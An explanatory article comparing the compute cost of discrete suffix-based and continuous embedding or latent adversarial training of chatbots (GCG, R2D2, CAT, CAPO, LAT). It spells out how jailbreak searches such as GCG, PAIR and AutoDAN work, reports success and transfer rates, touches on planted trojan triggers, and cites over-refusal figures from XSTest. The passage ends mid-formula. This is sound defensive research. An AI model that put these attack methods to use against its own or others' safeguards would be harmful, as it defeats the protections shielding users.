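# Continuous and discrete adversarial training of language models compared by compute cost

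## What is adversarial training, and what makes an attack discrete or continuous?

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters the network's inputs to make it fail, and the network learns to respond correctly to the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For a language model, failing usually means answering a request it should refuse. The alteration can be real text, which takes a long search to find, or small numerical shifts inside the model, which take only a few steps to find but which no user could type. Much of the research is about whether training against the numerical shifts also protects a model against the text.

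### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is typically a few thousand entries long. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for each position in the text. The model uses the last of these activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

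Tokens come from a fixed list, and there is nothing halfway between two of them. The model represents each token as an embedding, which is a point in a continuous space. Nearly all the points in that space correspond to no token, but the model's layers can still compute on them.

A model trained only to continue text will also continue harmful text, so developers train it further on examples and ratings that favour declining harmful requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call the result a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. Often it only has to get the model to start complying, because a model that has started tends to continue. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) exploit this tendency in their attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in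 Large Language Models*. Many automated attacks therefore look for an input that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a few words of agreement.

### Training as a game of two steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training for image classifiers as a single nested problem, and the later work on language models starts from their formula:

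$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for the right response to it, with x and y drawn from the training data D. The loss L increases as the model's response gets worse. The attacker may add any alteration δ from the permitted set S to the input.

The inner step (max) is the attack. It holds the model fixed and searches S for the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer step (min) holds the altered input fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on it. Training alternates between the two steps batch after batch, so each new attack targets a model that has already been trained on the earlier ones.

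If the outer step succeeds completely, the loss is small for every δ in S and no permitted attack works. This guarantee covers only S. It also depends on the inner search finding strong attacks, because a model trained on weak attacks learns to withstand only weak ones. For images, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around the same picture, and the runs ended at very similar losses. This suggests that a simple search gets close to the highest loss a gradient-based attacker can reach.

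Chatbots force two changes. An image classifier fails if it gives any wrong label, whereas the attacker of a chatbot wants a particular harmful answer, ŷ. In the chatbot version the inner step therefore looks for the input that makes ŷ most likely, and the outer step makes ŷ less likely and a refusal more likely. (So the inner step no longer maximises exactly the quantity that the outer step brings down, although people go on writing it as a min-max problem.)

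The other change concerns S. With images, researchers keep the alteration small because people aren't supposed to notice it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody inspects the prompts people send to a chatbot, so the attacker has little reason to hide anything and can write whatever fits in the model's context window. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. Text therefore has no natural S, and whoever trains the model has to choose one.

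### The two sets of permitted attacks

A discrete attack is made of real tokens. For a request x and a vocabulary V, the set that researchers have used most in training consists of the request followed by any m tokens at all:

$$S_{\text{suffix}}(x)=\{\,x \text{ followed by } s \;:\; s\in V^{m}\,\}$$

A second discrete set, which *MixAT* (2025) denotes R(x), contains all rewordings of the request, such as a plea, a piece of fiction or a professional query.

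A continuous attack leaves the tokens alone and shifts their embeddings. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give each of the n tokens in the request its own shift δᵢ and cap its size:

$$S_{\text{cont}}(x)=\{\,(e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_n+\delta_n) \;:\; \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

The vectors e₁ to eₙ are the true embeddings, and ε is the perturbation radius, so each embedding can move a small distance of at most ε from its true value. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations of the inner layers rather than the embeddings. In both cases, the person running the training chooses ε, and it doesn't describe an actual attacker.

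The choice of set strongly affects how much compute an attack needs, because the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a suffix of three, there are 10³ = 1,000 suffixes, and a computer could try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens, the length in the attack that Jain and colleagues tested, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. They allowed the attacker 513,000 model runs, spread over two models, which would be enough to try every one-token suffix and roughly one in two thousand of the two-token suffixes.

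An attacker who swaps tokens also can't just follow the gradient. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient, which gives how the probability of the harmful answer would change if an embedding moved a tiny distance. But swapping one token for another moves the embedding to a different point, possibly a distant one, where the gradient may be quite different. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising swaps, then has to run the model on many of them to learn which ones help.

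*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes tests in which researchers made sure beforehand that a successful adversarial input existed, but state-of-the-art text attacks failed to find it. So a model that withstands a discrete attack may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

Attacking embeddings mostly avoids this difficulty. Twenty tokens with 4,096 numbers each give the attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust, and a single backward pass computes the gradient for all of them at once. The attacker nudges every number in the direction that helps the attack, pulls any vector that has left its ball back to the edge, and repeats. Xhonneux and colleagues use ten such rounds. Jain and colleagues estimated that text attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, where a handful of gradient steps is usually enough.

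No suffix attack lies inside S_cont, whatever the radius, because a suffix adds new vectors after the request, while a continuous attack only moves the vectors already there. A rewording generally falls outside as well, since its tokens and length differ from the original's. The guarantee in the min-max formula therefore does not cover either type of attack when the training used only embedding shifts. Protection may still carry over, since a model that has learnt to refuse under heavy disturbance of one sort could well refuse under another, but only experiments can establish that. Xhonneux and colleagues make this the central question of their paper.

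### The attacks used in testing

Researchers mostly test models with text attacks, whichever kind they train against, because text is what users can send. Five attacks recur in the literature. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) repeatedly swaps tokens to build a suffix that is usually gibberish. PAP rewords the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. PAIR uses a second language model to prompt the target and revise the prompt after each reply. TAP works similarly but builds a tree of revisions and drops the unpromising branches. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to generate jailbreak prompts, recombining and mutating those that work best.

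GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, while PAIR, TAP and PAP only need to be able to send prompts. To elicit the same answer, GCG produces a string of nonsense and the other three produce polite, well-argued requests. A model trained to resist the nonsense may still comply with such a request.

### Measuring robustness and usefulness

The basic measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

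$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where xᵢ is an attack prompt, f(xᵢ) the model's reply, y the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants, and c a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Lower is better for the defender. Their benchmark, HarmBench, supplies 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text only, together with a classifier that agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. An attempt counts as a success even if it is incompetent, so malicious code with bugs in it still counts. This keeps a model's willingness apart from its skill.

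The measured ASR also depends on the test set-up. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under older scoring methods, changing the maximum length of the model's reply could change the ASR by up to 30%. Small samples add further uncertainty. GCG takes so much compute that Xhonneux and colleagues tested on only the first 40 requests of HarmBench's test set. Each request is therefore worth 2.5 percentage points, and even a perfect score of 0 out of 40 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of around 7%. Small gaps between methods in such tables are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

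Reporting a separate ASR for each attack also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try several. *MixAT* therefore introduces the at-least-one ASR, the share of requests on which at least one attack from a fixed list succeeds. Suppose two attacks each break 10 of 40 requests, so each has an ASR of 25%. The at-least-one ASR is 25% if they break the same 10 requests and 50% if they have none in common. Adding an attack to the list can raise the at-least-one ASR but never lower it, so figures from different lists are not comparable.

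A model that refused every request would score a perfect zero on these measures but be useless, so it is also necessary to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as how best to gut a fish or where to buy a can of coke, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but then answers. Over-refusal predates adversarial training of chatbots. Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

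Xhonneux and colleagues built a smaller test, Harmless, to check whether a model has learnt to refuse requests because of their phrasing, whatever they ask for. It consists of 40 innocent requests in the blunt imperative style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". Both tests are often scored by the share of requests answered, where higher is better.

The usual tests of capability are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers in open-ended conversations on a scale up to ten. MMLU tests knowledge, while MT-Bench comes closer to measuring how well a model serves a user in conversation.

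### Before 2024

Continuous adversarial training of language models is older than chatbots. Around 2020, several groups trained BERT, a Google model that reads and classifies text, and related models on shifted embeddings. Zhu and colleagues had published one such method, FreeLB, in 2019. Jain and colleagues note that the purpose was better performance rather than security. Training a model to give the same output for slightly shifted inputs smoothed its behaviour, and the smoother models generalised better to new text. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish the BERT work, which aimed to keep the answer the same under small changes that preserve meaning, from later work on chatbots, which aims to prevent any input from producing certain answers.

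The first attempts on chat models came in 2023. Jain and colleagues judged it infeasible to run an optimised text attack at every training step, since a single attack string could take hours to craft. Instead, they took harmful prompts that people had written during earlier safety testing, paired them with a stock refusal as the right response, and mixed them into the ordinary instruction data of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at a rate of one in five. The suffix attack succeeded 96% of the time both with and without the mixing. When they applied the same training to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers, it repeated "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions, and at lower mixing rates it repeated a single token over and over.

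Later papers cite the experiment as a failure of adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues call the early attempts ineffective, and Mazeika and colleagues refer to negative results. That is fair, but the experiment was a weak test of the idea. It had no inner step, because the prompts were fixed in advance and nothing searched for weaknesses in the model as it changed. The models also barely learnt to refuse. Even without an attack, the two trained versions complied with 94% and 89% of the harmful prompts, so an attack had little refusal to overcome.

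In October of the same year, Schwinn and colleagues attacked the embeddings of a chat model. They used gradient steps to adjust the vectors of all the attacked tokens at once, with no limit on the size of the shift. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the attack obtained the opening words of compliance every time, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Having no radius makes this attack easier than the bounded one in S_cont, so the result is better evidence of the attack's speed than of a model's fragility to small shifts. They presented the attack as a danger specific to open models, since a company's interface accepts only text and outsiders cannot supply vectors, but a developer training its own model can.

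## How does training against optimised suffixes work, and why is it expensive?

Nearly all the compute used to train a model against suffixes goes into the inner step, the search for a suffix that makes the model comply. The usual search is GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

### One step of GCG

The attacker begins with a harmful request x, adds a placeholder suffix s such as a row of exclamation marks, and chooses a target t, the opening words of a compliant reply. Zou and colleagues use a target that agrees and then restates the request, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. If the target were only "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, because that also makes "Sure" a likely first word. GCG looks for the suffix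 with the lowest loss

$$L(s) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x, s)$$

which is small when the model is likely to begin its reply with t.

With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to swap a single token, far too many to test one by one. GCG therefore starts each step with one forward and one backward pass to estimate how every swap would change the loss. These estimates are unreliable, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. For each position, it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, applies each to a separate copy of the suffix, and runs the model on every copy to compute its true loss. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the suffix for the next step.

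One step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, or 256,500 forward passes, for one suffix. Attacking two models at once takes twice as many, which matches the limit of 513,000 that Jain and colleagues set. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes per suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor.

GCG made automated suffix attacks a practical threat. It got the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to comply with 56% of harmful requests when it built a separate suffix for each. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models also worked on closed ones. When they tried several of these suffixes in turn, at least one succeeded for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, though for only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2.

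They were doubtful about training as a remedy. They noted that developers in computer vision almost never use the best defences against adversarial inputs, because these take too much compute, lower ordinary performance and protect only against a narrowly defined attack.

### R2D2

In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues presented R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. Running a new 20-minute search for every harmful example in every batch was impractical, so Mazeika and colleagues kept the attacks from one batch to the next, an idea from earlier work on fast adversarial training.

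R2D2 keeps a pool of test cases, each of which pairs an attack prompt with the harmful opening it is meant to produce. At every update, it draws some cases from the pool, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains the model on the result. The improved suffixes go back into the pool, so the next search on the same case continues where the last one stopped. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

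The training loss has three terms. If r is a fixed refusal, t the harmful opening, and x the attack prompt with its suffix, then

$$L_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(r \mid x)}_{\text{toward}} \; \underbrace{-\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}} \; + \; L_{\text{utility}}$$

The toward term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The away term falls as the harmful opening becomes less likely, from about 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 to about 0.1 at a probability of 0.1, so pushing the probability down further gains little. The utility term is the ordinary training loss on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that without it, the model can start answering every prompt with the same refusal.

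Accounts of the run's size differ. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 cases each, drawn from a pool of 180, which implies 4,000 rounds of attack. Xhonneux and colleagues, who take the batch size from the project's public code, count 2,000 updates, each with 224 ordinary examples and 32 harmful ones, which implies 64,000 rounds. This sixteenfold gap affects the compute estimate for the whole run, but not for attacking one example, which takes five GCG steps in both accounts.

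### The cost of one adversarial example

With m search steps and B candidates per step, the number of passes for one example is

$$\underbrace{m(B+1)}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{m}_{\text{backward}} = 5 \times 513 + 5 = 2{,}570$$

A full attack of 500 steps takes 257,000 passes by the same formula, so the pool cuts the number of passes per attack by a factor of a hundred. Running 4,000 attacks from scratch at 20 minutes each would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, whereas Mazeika and colleagues completed their entire run in 128.

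The search for attacks still accounts for more than 99% of the passes in each update. In the batch that Xhonneux and colleagues describe, attacking 32 examples takes 32 × 2,570 = 82,240 passes. The training itself takes only 576: one forward and one backward pass for each of the 224 ordinary examples, and two of each for each of the 32 harmful ones, which have both a toward and an away term. A faster way of updating the model would therefore barely reduce the total.

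The pool also probably makes the training suffixes weaker than those from a full 500-step GCG attack on a fixed model. In Mazeika and colleagues' set-up, R2D2 draws each case about 22 times over the run, so even a suffix that escapes every reset gets only about 110 GCG steps. A case gets about 11 steps between resets. The model also changes during training, so a swap that helped at one update may be useless a few updates later.

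The training suffixes were strong enough for the model to learn resistance to new ones. When Mazeika and colleagues ran full GCG attacks on the finished model, the search could no longer reach a low loss and rarely obtained a harmful answer. Resistance to PAIR and TAP, which write fluent prompts, improved much less, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that broad protection may require training against several different attacks. Each discrete attack added to training needs its own search, which takes more compute.

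### Searching less often, or with fewer trials

A trainer can reduce the search further than R2D2 does by running it only occasionally. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Ge and colleagues (2023) generated new attacks only four times during training. Other groups train a second language model to write attacks, then fine-tune the target model on its output. Once trained, this generator can produce attacks without a new token-by-token search for each request. Xhonneux and colleagues class this approach as data augmentation rather than true adversarial training, because the attacks don't adapt as the target model learns. The less often the attacks change, the more the method resembles Jain and colleagues' use of fixed prompts, which had little success.

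A universal suffix is another way to reduce the compute needed per training example, because one long search could supply an attack for any number of examples. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests together, and on the Llama 2 chat model it then worked for 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. But a model trained repeatedly on the same suffix may learn to recognise that string and remain vulnerable to others.

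It is harder to save on the 512 trial runs. Two older methods, PEZ and GBDA, search for text mainly by gradient steps and do without GCG's large batch of trials. Zou and colleagues tested both on the task of making a model produce an exact harmful sentence, and neither succeeded once. When the task was only to obtain compliance, the two methods reached 11% and 4% on Vicuna, an open chat model, against 99% for GCG. On the Llama 2 chat model both scored zero. Gradients alone were evidently a poor guide to which tokens would work. (Geisler and colleagues returned to the idea in 2024 with a text attack that does its optimising in the continuous space.)

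The choice of candidates also affects how strong the attacks are. AutoPrompt, which GCG builds on, also tests 512 candidates per step, but it tries them all at one preselected position in the suffix. GCG spreads them over the whole suffix. This small change raised the success rate at eliciting exact sentences from 25% to 88% on Vicuna and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2, with the same number of trial runs. A better search therefore gives the trainer stronger attacks for the same compute, but each step still needs hundreds of passes.

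### Training on short suffixes

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to reduce compute. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more memory and time to optimise. Fu and colleagues argue that a defender only needs to train on suffixes as long as the square root of the attacker's suffix length, up to a constant factor.

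The theorem is about a much simpler system than a chatbot, a single attention layer without the usual non-linear function. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear rule, each a vector xᵢ with d entries and its label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new vector whose label the model must predict. The hidden rule w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples. An attacker appends M further examples and shifts each of their vectors by at most ε, without changing the labels, to try to maximise the squared error of the prediction. Training uses attacks with M_train shifted examples, and the test uses M_test.

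For this system, Fu and colleagues bound the error under attack by

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the attack lengths, and it grows with the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, M_test² grows sixteenfold. The defender only has to double the length of the training suffixes to cancel this, because M_train⁴ then grows sixteenfold too.

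The proof assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the true adversarial loss, that it continues for an unlimited time, and that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt. The theorem's bound is also loose, because before simplification it contains a term equal to four times the error of a model that always predicts zero. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect square-root scaling, but it can't establish that the trained model predicts well under attack.

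The attack in the theorem is also continuous, since it moves vectors within a ball. Fu and colleagues justify this by writing each token as a vector of zeros with a single 1 in it. Replacing one token with another then moves the vector by √2, which fits inside a ball of that radius. The ball also contains infinitely many points that are not tokens, so the correspondence is loose. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) cites the result in support of continuous adversarial training, but Fu and colleagues trained on real GCG suffixes in their chatbot experiments.

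Those experiments covered five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Fu and colleagues trained six versions of each model, using suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They used a toward term and a utility term but no away term, and adjusted only small add-on matrices in the attention layers. They then attacked the models on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every test, including attacks with suffixes six times as long as those used in training.

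To test the scaling, Fu and colleagues correlated the attack success rate with √M_test / M_train over the 48 combinations of training and test suffix length. Against GCG, the correlation was above 0.7 for all five models. It was less consistent against other suffix searches. On Llama 3, it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, neither statistically significant. Two further searches often showed no correlation because the trained models resisted nearly every attempt. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on GCG alone may not generalise well to unseen attacks, though success rates stayed at or below 50% even on the models with weak correlations.

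These correlations confirm that attacks succeed less often when training suffixes are longer and more often when test suffixes are longer. They are weaker evidence for the square root, since the success rate would probably also correlate with the plain ratio M_test / M_train. The result with 20-token training may be more useful to a defender than the formula, because it doesn't depend on the exact form of the scaling.

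Fu and colleagues also tested attacks that use no suffix. The table gives the training time and their results for Vicuna against PAIR and DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested fictional scenes.

| Training suffix (tokens) | Training time (hours) | PAIR success rate | DeepInception success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 84% | 76% |
| 5 | 10.2 | 53% | 39% |
| 10 | 11.3 | 48% | 15% |
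| 20 | 13.8 | 42% | 0% |
| 30 | 16.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 40 | 18.2 | 44% | 0% |
| 50 | 20.4 | 55% | 0% |

DeepInception stopped working once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. PAIR's success rate fell somewhat with the shortest suffixes and then stayed at around half, with no clear trend. Similarly, on Qwen2.5 it fell from 71% to about 20% at five tokens and stayed near that level. Training on longer suffixes therefore seems to protect mainly against attacks that use longer suffixes. The training also made the models somewhat less useful, though when another language model compared their answers with those of an OpenAI model from 2022, theirs still won close to half the time or more.

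Shorter suffixes are worth using, but they save only a modest amount of training time. Going from 50 tokens to 20 cuts the time by about a third, and going from 50 to 5 only halves it. The formula for the compute per example includes the number of steps and the number of candidates but not the length of the suffix. A shorter suffix makes each pass a little faster, but GCG makes just as many passes, and each pass still has to process the request and the target. Averaged over the five models, training time rises almost linearly with suffix length, and extrapolating to a length of zero gives about eight and a half hours. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still called adversarial training often impractical for language models because of the compute needed to generate discrete attacks.

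### When attackers spend more

An attacker can still search for longer, however much compute a defender saves in training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) states that many modern attacks succeed more often when they get more compute. A test with one fixed attack budget on a few sizes of model therefore supports only limited conclusions, since a larger budget for either attack or defence could change the success rate drastically. In computer vision, researchers have measured how robustness grows with the compute spent on adversarial training, and they concluded that scale alone was not a full solution.

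Training against optimised suffixes takes much more compute than attacking with them. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes in a whole R2D2 run, which is enough for roughly 640 full GCG attacks of 500 steps each. An attacker who wants one particular answer needs only one of those attacks to succeed.

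## How does training against continuous attacks work?

Training against continuous attacks alternates between attacking the model and updating it, as R2D2 does, but each attack consists of a few gradient steps on vectors inside the model. The attack doesn't choose tokens, so there are no candidate suffixes to test. Xhonneux and colleagues' two methods, CAT and CAPO, shift the prompt's embeddings, while latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts activations in later layers.

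### The attack in CAT

CAT stands for continuous adversarial training. Each harmful training example has three parts: a request x, the harmful reply ŷ that an attacker would want, and a safe reply y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The lookup table converts the request into embeddings, and each embedding gets its own shift. The attack then adjusts all the shifts together:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

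The gradient has one entry for every number in every embedding. A positive entry means that raising that number would make the harmful reply more likely. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every number moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then shortens any shift longer than ε to length ε. CAT takes ten of these steps while keeping the model's weights fixed.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (0.50, 0.30), with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. After a few steps the shift is (0.08, −0.05), which has a length of about 0.094 and so lies inside the ball. The gradient is now (2.5, −0.1), and its signs are (+1, −1). The step changes the shift to (0.12, −0.09), whose length is

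$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.09^2} = 0.15$$

This is too long, so the projection multiplies both numbers by 0.10/0.15 and gives (0.08, −0.06). The model now receives the embedding (0.58, 0.24). The first number is the same as before this step because the step moved the shift out of the ball and the projection moved it back to a slightly different point on the edge. Once a shift reaches the edge, further steps can change its direction but can't make it longer.

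### The three losses in CAT

After the tenth step, CAT holds the shifts fixed and updates the model to lower

$$L_{\text{CAT}} = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The three terms have the same roles as in R2D2. The utility term uses a harmless UltraChat conversation, with request x_u and reply y_u, that the attack does not alter. The toward and away terms use the same shift, even though the attack is optimized only to make ŷ more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues note that a second attack could be optimized to make the refusal less likely, but this would take more compute.

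R2D2's away term, −log(1 − p), levels off once the harmful reply's probability p is low. CAT's version, log p, has no lower bound. Halving p lowers it by 0.69 (before weighting) whether p starts at one half or one in a million, so the model can keep reducing its total loss by suppressing a reply it would almost never give. In preliminary experiments, the away term tended to dominate, and models that pushed it very far stopped answering harmless requests. The toward term caused similar problems. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's version, but found no model trained with it that was both robust and reasonably useful.

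They therefore cut the toward and away losses off at a threshold c. If L′ is the original loss, the version that fits this purpose is

$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' \ge c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' < c \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the slope of the loss drops to a thousandth of its former value, so lowering the loss further has little effect on training. The paper's appendix describes clamping values below the threshold, but the printed formula reverses the inequality, which would switch off learning while the model is still failing. The toward threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the refusal. The away threshold is −5, or about 0.7% for the harmful reply, except on Llama 2, where it is −7.5.

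As in R2D2, the utility data keep the model from refusing everything, because a blanket refusal raises the utility loss. CAT uses seven harmless examples for each harmful one, so a batch of 64 has 56 harmless examples and 8 harmful ones. R2D2's public code uses the same ratio, so CAT seems more likely to have taken it from earlier work than to have tuned it.

Xhonneux and colleagues also reduce CAT's memory use by training only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, in each linear layer and storing the original weights with 4 bits per number.

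### CAPO and its reference model

Utility data have a drawback of their own, since they can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) does without them. It adapts a method called identity preference optimisation, or IPO, which trains a model to prefer one reply to another by a fixed margin relative to a frozen copy of the original model. If θ₀ denotes the original weights, CAPO computes

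$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}$$

and minimises

$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The attack is the same as in CAT. The numerators use the model in training with the shifted prompt, and the denominators use the frozen copy with the original prompt.

A model's margin is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful reply, and h is the trained model's margin under attack minus the original model's margin without an attack. For example, the original model might give the refusal a log-probability of −2 and the harmful reply −6, for a margin of 4. Early in training, the trained model under attack might give them −9 and −1, for a margin of −8, so h = −12. With β = 0.25, the value used for Gemma, a small open model from Google, the target for h is 1/(2β)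 = 2 and the loss is (−12 − 2)² = 196. The loss reaches zero when the margin under attack is 6. If training overshoots to a margin of 10, the loss rises to 16 and the next update moves the margin back toward 6.

The model therefore has to refuse under attack slightly more firmly than the original model refused without one, and refusing more firmly than that doesn't reduce the loss. This finite target is CAPO's main protection against refusing everything, and it makes CAT's cut-offs unnecessary. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on drifting away from the original model. However, the loss contains only harmful prompts, so it doesn't directly measure replies to harmless ones, which benefit because training tends to change the weights less.

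If the attack also applied to the frozen copy, the trained model would be compared with a model that already favours the harmful reply. In the example, the original model's margin under attack is −8, so the target would be −6, and the trained model would still strongly favour the harmful reply. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking the frozen copy made training unstable. They suggest that the original model's probability of refusing without an attack is already roughly the desirable one.

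CAPO suits models that have already learnt to refuse, because a fixed β sets the target margin a fixed amount above the original model's. If the original model prefers the harmful reply even without an attack, say with a margin of −5, then by the same arithmetic CAPO's loss is zero at a margin of −3, where the model still prefers the harmful reply.

The preference loss alone does not make a model robust. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with the IPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points in either direction, equivalent to one request out of 40.

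### Untargeted LAT

Embeddings are only the first vectors that a language model computes. LAT applies the same idea further up. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model in two at a chosen layer. If a(x) stands for the activations at that layer and g for all the layers above it, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(a_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

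This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the shift applied inside the network instead of to the input. The attack is untargeted, meaning the shift is chosen to make the right reply less likely, not to produce a particular wrong one. Training therefore needs only ordinary prompts with good replies and no examples of the harmful behaviour.

The argument for attacking inner layers is that a model has a vast number of possible inputs, while its later activations represent what it has read in a more compressed and abstract form. A prompt that triggers a hidden failure may be very hard to find, but the internal state behind the failure may be only a short distance from an ordinary one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) similarly argues that perturbing abstract features can activate failures that have no example in the training data. Casper and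 colleagues want the model to withstand problems its developers did not foresee, such as trojans, which are secret trigger phrases that somebody planted through the training data. They don't expect real attackers to reach the activations.

Many internal states correspond to no possible prompt, so the attack could waste computation on meaningless ones. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues clip the shifted activations to the range of values that occur in the same batch without an attack. They apply the shifts to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In their tests, shifting the residual stream consistently worked better than shifting the attention queries, keys or values.

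They compared LAT at layer 4 of 32 with the same training on embeddings and with random shifts of equal size, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and two datasets. They first taught the model a mixture of good and bad replies and planted eight trojans. Then they trained it on 10,000 good replies under one of the three kinds of shift, to see which made it forget the bad replies and the trojans.

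For the bad replies, LAT beat embedding shifts on one dataset and roughly matched them on the other. For the trojans, each method performed best once. In some configurations, all three methods, including random shifts, entrenched a trojan more deeply. LAT had a clearer advantage in image classification, but there Casper and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training on altered images. They did not test jailbreaks. Their results therefore give only a modest reason to perturb layers deeper than the embeddings when training chatbots.

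### Targeted LAT

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a harmful reply to aim for, as CAT does. If p(·) is the probability of a reply when the shift is present, the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log p(\hat y) - \log\big(1-p(y)\big)$$

and the model then minimises

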